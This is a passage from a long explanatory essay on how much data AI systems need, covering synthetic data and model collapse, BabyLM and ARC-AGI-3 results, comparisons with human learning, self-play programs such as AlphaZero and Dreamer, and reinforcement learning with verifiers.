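This kind of collapse depends on discarding the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. Errors kept growing when the researchers replaced the old data but levelled off when they kept it. The students in Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, since they trained on a mixture of real and generated text and did better than a teacher of the same size. Selecting the output also helps, because a proof checker or a set of software tests adds information that the generator lacked.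 This is how reinforcement learning can produce useful data.

Collapse is therefore a poor argument against synthetic data that a developer produces deliberately and uses alongside a permanent collection of human text. The risk is greater for text that developers gather from the web without knowing who or what wrote it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to the researchers' own estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of collapse.

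### How much compute do the savings take?

Most of these methods reduce the need for new data by using more compute. A second pass over a dataset takes as many operations as the first. Masked-input regularisation processes every passage twice, which roughly doubles the work in each training step. If the generator is the same size as the new model, producing synthetic text adds about a third to the compute needed to train on it. If the generator is ten times larger, producing the text takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

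Ensembles take even more compute, so they make sense only when a developer can't get enough fresh text. Kim and colleagues generally trained each model in an ensemble for twice the number of passes that worked best for a single model. For five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, this would mean 16 passes per model, or about 1.3 × 10^20 operations in total. With plenty of fresh text, a developer could use the same compute to train a model with about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, 100 times as much text as the ensemble had.

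Developers will find this trade more attractive if compute keeps growing much faster than text. But each recipe has a limit that more compute cannot overcome. If the fivefold saving held for frontier models, it would cover about two years of growth in training sets at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year. DeepSeek's largest model would then need 6.6 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, still about 33,000 times as much language as a person takes in while growing up.

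## Why do people learn from so much less data?

People show that a general learner can learn from just a few hundred million words. Whether a superhuman system could learn from as few depends on what allows people to do so.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower estimate of two to seven million words heard a year, which would be 36 to 126 million by the age of 18. Across this range of estimates, DeepSeek's model trained on 120,000 to 690,000 times as much language as a person. Patel concludes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's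 models.

Comparing the amounts of text doesn't quite show that people learn more efficiently, because a frontier model ends up with much broader knowledge than any one person. Its trillions of training tokens cover tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar, among other subjects. A fairer test would train a model on only as much text as a person gets, then measure what it has learned.

### What can a model learn from 100 million words?

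The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, runs this test. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' own collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the rules also limit a model with 100 million words of text to reading a billion words in total, counting repeats.

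Models learn grammar well from this much text. One standard test gives a model two sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners of the first round beat Llama 2 on the challenge's evaluation as a whole.

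The models learn much less about the world. A similar test uses pairs of sentences in which only one makes sense, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score on the 2026 leaderboard for models trained on 100 million words was 59.5 per cent. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker broke the unspoken rules of conversation, such as keeping to the point.

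These small models also lack robust in-context learning. When the organisers tried to replace some of their tests with ones that put the task in the prompt, the models couldn't do them reliably. The organisers cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a whole childhood. A five-year-old can follow the rules of a new game after hearing them once. Today's models can also learn quickly from a prompt, but they need a lot of data to acquire that ability.

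Progress has also been uneven. In 2025, the organisers used the previous year's winning design as a baseline for the 100-million-word track, and none of the new models beat it. The best new model averaged 39.0 across all the tests, compared with 43.5 for the best baseline. New models did better than the baselines in the 10-million-word track, by 42.3 to 37.4. Some of the tests measure how closely a model resembles people, for example whether the words it has trouble predicting are the ones readers linger over. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that neither its own models nor the baselines did well on these tests.

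BabyLM provides some evidence on two popular explanations for children's efficiency. One is that parents and schools teach easy things first. Many entrants have put their texts in order of difficulty, but changes to the training objective or the network design have worked better. The other is that children get feedback. In 2025, entrants could have a larger model correct or score what their own model wrote. The best of these systems averaged 37.6, compared with 43.5 for a model that only read text. Neither technique has made these models learn like children, but that doesn't rule out either explanation for real children, who ask their own questions and get answers from someone who knows them.

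### Do the senses supply the missing data?

A child sees, hears and touches things while learning to talk, so a count of words leaves out most of what the child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has taken in. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second and that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. The total is 1.15 million gigabytes, nearly 60 times the 20,000 gigabytes in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

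The figure of 80 bits a second per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or about 10 bits for each of its roughly one million fibres. The second eye also adds little information, because it sees nearly the same scene as the first. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes both corrections and estimates a total of about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. That is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at four bits per token.

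Patel instead puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times less than the text used to train a frontier model. The two estimates differ because they convert vision into tokens differently. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 for each waking second, while the other estimate's 12 million bits a second would be three million tokens at four bits each. The right figure depends on how much of the input is new, and most of what a child sees doesn't change from one second to the next.

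People born blind are better evidence than either calculation. By Byrnes's rough estimate, more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on the sheer quantity of sensory data.

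This doesn't show that a person could learn from text alone. One per cent of 2.4 × 10^15 bits is still as much data as six trillion tokens of text, and a blind child can pick things up, drop them and find out what happens. Patel also argues that deaf people get by on far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but this argument is weaker. Signed conversation is language too, and deaf children without access to speech or sign in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language.

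Adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in its track for text and images beat the organisers' baselines. The third round had only one such entry, which scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the better baseline. BabyLM dropped the separate track in 2026. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects, and the organisers think that supplying the images in an already processed form may have held the models back.

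### What could evolution supply?

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of learning. But the size of the genome limits how much of that learning it can pass on. It has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel gives three gigabytes, but the lower figure strengthens the argument.) DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, about 17,000 for each bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each synapse the way a file of trained parameters specifies each parameter.

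Patel thinks that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, meaning the things that the brain learns to reduce or increase. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery. Hunger, pain, the wish for approval and curiosity all direct a child towards useful experience, and a genome could describe them compactly. Curiosity seems to help machines too. Agent57, a reinforcement learning program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where ordinary programs had failed because points are so rare.

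A small genome could also carry strong assumptions about the world. The assumptions built into EMPA, the program that learned simple video games about as efficiently as people, would fit on a page or two. The genome's limited storage therefore rules out inheriting detailed knowledge, but not a compact set of assumptions that greatly reduces the need for data.

If people get their efficiency this way, developers would have to find such a prior themselves. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares each animal's life to a single trial in an enormous search, and predicts that developers would have to replace at least part of that search with hand design or computing power. Even if pretraining only catches a model up with a newborn, evolution doesn't explain why, as Patel points out, the pretrained model still needs far more examples than an adult does to learn each new skill.

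### How much does experience explain?

An adult trying something new can draw on decades of experience. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much this experience matters in a simple platform game with ladders to climb and monsters to avoid. They made versions of the game that hid familiar cues. Some replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, or used background textures that made it hard to tell which surfaces would support the player. Others gave different appearances to things that worked the same way, or turned the whole game on its side.

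Individual changes to the game slowed players considerably. When Dubey and colleagues masked the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version of the game. Most of the changes hardly affected it because it had never used those cues.

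Familiarity therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game. Even in the hardest version, people still had plenty of other knowledge. For example, they expected objects to continue to exist and key presses to make something happen. Nobody has tested an adult without that knowledge, so the full effect of experience could be much larger.

Patel's best-known example is driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, the self-driving car companies Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

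The numbers support this only in part. A person is awake for about 93,000 hours in sixteen years. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads. At 30 miles an hour, that takes about 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times as long. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which takes roughly 3,600 times as long at the same speed. The companies don't necessarily train on all of these miles, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds about 33 million hours.

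Part of the difference may come from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, the driver's brain is about 3,000 times larger than the largest model that would fit. More driving data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point.

Byrnes answers the point about experience with a thought experiment. Suppose someone gave a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. If any known algorithm could become a competent driver that way, Byrnes argues, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that some ideas are missing, but argues that the result would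 also be too big for a car. It gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is much more than a teenager gets in lessons but much less than a teenager's total experience.

The gap between people and robots is harder to explain by experience. Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control, partly because they already know how to reach for a cup and what it is for. But developers have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations to train robots, at least ten times as long as a person has been awake by adulthood, and Patel says these are still not enough for complex, open-ended tasks. Demonstrations cover a narrower range of experience than a childhood, though, and the robot doesn't control what they show.

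### Is the brain simply a bigger network?

Larger networks need less data, and the brain may be larger than any of today's networks. Patel's figures imply that it is about 20 times the size of a frontier model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the ratio at 15, comparing 150 trillion synapses with 10 trillion parameters. But the scaling formulas imply that even an infinitely large model would typically still need about an eighth of the data to reach the same loss, so size can explain only a small part of the difference in language data.

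Nobody knows whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. This suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain. But much of what a cell does may be irrelevant to thinking. Byrnes compares the cell to a transistor, which engineers describe with 22 parameters even though it serves as an on-off switch. Beniaguev and colleagues also didn't test how many nerve cells it would take to imitate an artificial network.

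Byrnes rejects the comparison on more basic grounds, arguing that a brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world and has circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers. On this view, enlarging a language model improves it but doesn't make it learn the way a brain does.

Loss is also a questionable measure for comparing people with language models. Even the models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token, so by that measure no amount of data would bring a person to a model's level. Some of a model's extra data goes into learning to predict exact wording, a skill that people never acquire and don't need in order to understand a story.

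### A trained model against an educated adult

An educated adult who learns something new should be compared with a model that has finished training. ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the researcher François Chollet, comes close to making this comparison. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers helps little.

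The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and uses games instead. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number that people took on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The score therefore directly measures how much fresh data a player needs.

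The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had reached 99.9 per cent and had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It described each game as a set of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used the rules to plan. EMPA worked in a similar way, but researchers had written the language for its rules.

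| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The figures in the last three rows are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns reflect a dispute over how to run the test. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, the developer's software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the early scores were low largely because the models lacked this memory. In one game where no frontier model had got past the first level, an earlier OpenAI model solved all six levels with these settings.

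ARC Prize, which runs the tests, uses the standard set-up to compare different companies' models on equal terms. Letting a model keep its reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players can remember thoughts they didn't write down.

A more basic dispute is whether ARC-AGI measures efficient learning at all. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, thinks it does only if one ignores pretrained language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic data or on assumptions built in by people. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on little more than the puzzles themselves. It solved 44 per cent of the public test for ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of the one for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.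 The best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles.

Built-in assumptions can help without any pretraining. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network but with built-in pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as objects. It searches for a short program that explains each puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the second version's public puzzles, with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each.

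Vakde's restriction is reasonable for studying how a system learns from nothing, but not for testing whether a trained system can learn a new task as quickly as an adult. Adults bring prior knowledge to the puzzles, so that test has to let both use what they already know.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 kept a puzzle if at least two of the nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. "Solvable by humans" therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves every puzzle. On the first version of ARC-AGI, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the public test puzzles.

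Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a pretrained model can learn a small, unfamiliar world from as little experience as a person needs, without changing its parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests ideas about a game with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

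Patel's evidence about new skills is instead about changing a model's parameters so that a skill lasts. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Companies also hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. People have no such division between learning within a task and learning that lasts, because what they work out in the morning can become a lasting skill by the end of the week. A game of ARC-AGI-3 is also far simpler than a job, where the important facts may emerge over months and a worker can't start over after a mistake. So models have caught up with people at learning within a small task, but not at turning a little experience into lasting expertise.

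### Three conclusions from the same difference

Byrnes concludes that a much better learning algorithm exists but hasn't been found. Byrnes guesses that an AI with human-level general ability and speed would need only about "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, even for training from scratch. Byrnes bases this guess mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

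Albert Gu, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *More learning, less data* that since people learn from far less data, some combination of algorithm, objective and network design must exist that can do the same. This is the part of the argument that is hardest to dispute. But the existence of brains doesn't show how much computing power such a method would take on a chip, or how long it would take to find. It also doesn't show that the method could start from nothing, since every brain inherits the results of evolution.

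Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that today's systems lack something fundamental and infers that general AI is a long way off because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. But not knowing how to solve a problem is weak evidence about when someone will solve it. In March 2026, an observer could have cited the score of 0.51 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that models were nowhere near people at learning unfamiliar games, but six months later that was no longer true.

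*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects the shared premise and attributes most of the difference to unfair comparisons, small models and developers having no reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. It argues that familiar methods could close most of the remaining gap, including larger models, synthetic data, repeated training on old experience and practice inside a learned model of the world. Nearly all of these methods use more computation for each real example, so the author expects that training a generally human-level system would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best home graphics chip could provide.

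The essay is persuasive about the unfair comparisons, which account for much of the difference in driving and video games. It is less convincing about language, where the measured reductions in data from larger models and better training methods fall far short of a factor of 100,000, and where models trained on only as much text as a child encounters still know little about the world. Its remedies have worked best in games and other narrow settings. As the author acknowledges, nobody has yet shown that they work across the full range of tasks language models handle.

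A system could also become superhuman without learning as efficiently as a person. The essay argues that AI could automate many jobs even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people do, because a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it can afford. Patel agrees that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training when they spread the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficient training works for tasks that many people do in similar ways, since one round of training serves them all. It works much less well for jobs that bring a new kind of problem every day, because there may be only a few examples to learn from and no time to collect more.

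## Can a system become superhuman without human examples?

Since 2017, systems have been able to become superhuman at some games without human examples. A program that can practise by itself doesn't need people to supply examples, and slow learning matters less when practice requires only computing power.

### How self-play works

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random parameters and learned from no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, and the other is an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At first, both are meaningless. Training then repeats a loop:

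1. Before each move, the program searches ahead 1,600 times from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into probabilities. These are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because they reflect what might happen several moves later. The program uses them to choose moves for both sides.
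3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search's probabilities and its estimates move closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for each position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

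where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, and the sum runs over the possible moves. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's. The second term is the same kind of penalty that language models train on. A language model learns to match the next word that a person wrote, while AlphaGo Zero learns to match the result of its own search.

Search therefore makes a weak player somewhat stronger, and the network learns to imitate the stronger player. The fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75 per cent of games.

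After training for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master used a similar algorithm but also learned from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting expert moves, but imitating those games was not a way to become much better than the people who played them.

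Self-play needs an enormous number of games. Someone who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, less than a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's total for the three-day run. The program also learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, simple capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

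AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, all played against itself. The chess version overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and later won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against it. DeepMind used most of the hardware to produce data, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and only 64, of a newer type, training the networks on them.

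AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a general form of learning from a blank slate, "albeit limited to three games". These games also suit self-play unusually well. The program can use the rules to simulate any sequence of moves exactly and find out who won, and its opponent is always about as good as it is.

### StarCraft and the need for human games

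StarCraft II is much harder to learn through self-play. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the program trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. At about ten minutes each, that is 18 years of play. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84 per cent of ranked players.

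The program then improved through 44 days of reinforcement learning in a league of almost 900 saved versions of itself and its rivals. Some of these rivals trained to find weaknesses in the main players. The program needed the league because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only against its latest version may cycle through the same strategies without improving.

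Human games remained important during this stage. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will play worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. The researchers therefore penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a person's strategy. In a simplified version of the experiment, the program reached a rating of 1,540 with all this help but only 149 without any human data, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game.

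AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, which is excellent but not superhuman in the sense of better than the best people. This method did badly without human games, but the experiment doesn't prove that StarCraft requires them. In Dota 2, another complex video game, OpenAI's program beat a professional team after self-play. But as Vinyals and colleagues point out, its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand and simplified some of the rules. Human knowledge can enter a system through rewards as well as examples.

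### Learning inside a world model

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to search ahead, but few real tasks come with complete rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removed this requirement by learning a world model (a simulator of its environment) and searching inside it.

MuZero's model predicts the immediate reward, the likely best move and the eventual result, which are all its search needs. It doesn't predict what the next screen will look like. The program plays the real game, compares these predictions with what happened and adjusts the model. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

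MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, but it needed 20 billion frames of each, or more than ten years of continuous play. A second version used only 200 million frames, about 39 days. It saved data by searching old games again with its latest network and learning from the better answers. The median score fell from about 20 times the human testers' to about seven times.

EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, reduces this to about two hours. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on 26 Atari games, scaling scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. The program's average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29.

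The paper calls this "super-human performance", but the program beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. Very high scores on a few games raise the average, which drops to about 1.5 without Breakout and Demon Attack.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
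| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |

EfficientZero V2 does best when rewards come often enough to guide it. It never scored a point in Freeway, where a player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road. A world model can help a program learn more from rewards it has already found, but it can't do much with a reward the program has never come across.

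Errors in the model also limit how far ahead the program can usefully practise, because each simulated step builds on the last. Wang and colleagues therefore use real rewards early in training, when the model is poor, and later use the model's estimates for older experience.

### Minecraft without playing Minecraft

The Dreamer programs take this approach furthest. In *Minecraft*, players explore a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, they must gather materials and make tools in a long series of steps, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third Dreamer program was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data. Every version the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play.

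Dreamer 4 was trained without any live play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. The program first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier ones and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions and learned to choose actions that led to more predicted successes.

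The researchers then put Dreamer 4 in the real game for the first time. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long attempts, and made an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. An imitation program built on a pretrained model of images and text made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. An earlier program from OpenAI had used about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4 and rarely got beyond making sticks.

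Dreamer 4 is still far worse than an experienced player. Its world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes items in the player's inventory for no reason. But learning without live practice would be valuable for robots, since a half-trained robot can break things or hurt people.

Much of the necessary data could also be ordinary video, without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as a model trained with all the recorded actions. On two measures of accuracy, it achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement gained from the full set of actions.

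### Does imagined experience count as data?

Whether imagined experience counts as data depends, as with AlphaZero's games against itself, on why we are counting. It doesn't count for a developer short of recordings, because practice inside a learned model adds no new facts about the world. Everything Dreamer 4 learned about Minecraft came from the recordings, so if they had never shown lava, imagined play could not have taught it that lava burns.

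Simulated play should count as experience when we compare a program with people, because the program still has to go through it. A program that needs two hours of real play and years of simulated play hasn't learned the way a person does in two hours. People also rehearse in their heads, but this usually takes attention away from their surroundings, so they can't fit millions of rehearsed games into a childhood.

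The distinction between simulated and real experience hardly matters for Go and chess, because the rules define the game completely, so a game AlphaZero plays inside a computer is a real game. When the model is learned, however, the program may become very good at exploiting mistakes in the model that don't exist in the real world.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

A language model working on a mathematics problem has no opponent, but a verifier can check its answers, much as the rules of a game determine who wins. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the verifier scores each one 1 for success or 0 for failure. The credit for each attempt depends on its score minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures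 get −0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight fail, every attempt gets a credit of zero and the model learns nothing. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a billion tries, the chance falls to about one in a million.

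Self-play avoids this difficulty. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so there is always a success to learn from, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. There is no such gradual path to proving a hard theorem, so a language model has to get its first successes from somewhere else. So far that has mostly been pretraining on human text.

### How many problems does a model need?

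After pretraining, a model may need very few problems for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an experiment with a small model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on a single problem raised its score on a standard 500-problem test from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,200 problems gave about the same result.

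However, all but 8.6 points of this gain came from learning to present answers in the required form. Each training batch also consisted of copies of the one problem, so the model attempted it a huge number of times.

A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues have one model both write and solve small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will output. A computer runs the program to check the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves, and the most reward for one that it solves only occasionally. This keeps the puzzles matched to the model's ability, as self-play does with opponents. On average, the resulting model did better at mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it too started from a pretrained model, so only the last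 stage of its training did without human examples.

These results raise the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

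*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives even stronger evidence that some of the ability was already there. Rewarding one model at random raised its score on the same 500-problem test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. The effect mostly disappeared in other families of models, which suggests it depended on how the first model was pretrained.

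By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on about 136,000 varied problems. *ProRL* reports that the trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will finish the task without a mistake about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about nine times in ten, even if it has learned no new kind of step.

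### New mathematics from models trained on human text

The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test of whether such systems can go beyond people, because nobody had written down the answers. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. These figures exclude the data and computing power used to train the model.

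*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A system can therefore find an answer when no human example of that answer exists.

But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which worked out Go from the rules alone, these systems learned from a great deal of human mathematics and then went further. How much the Navier–Stokes proof relied on recent human work is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

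### Where checking is slow or a matter of judgement

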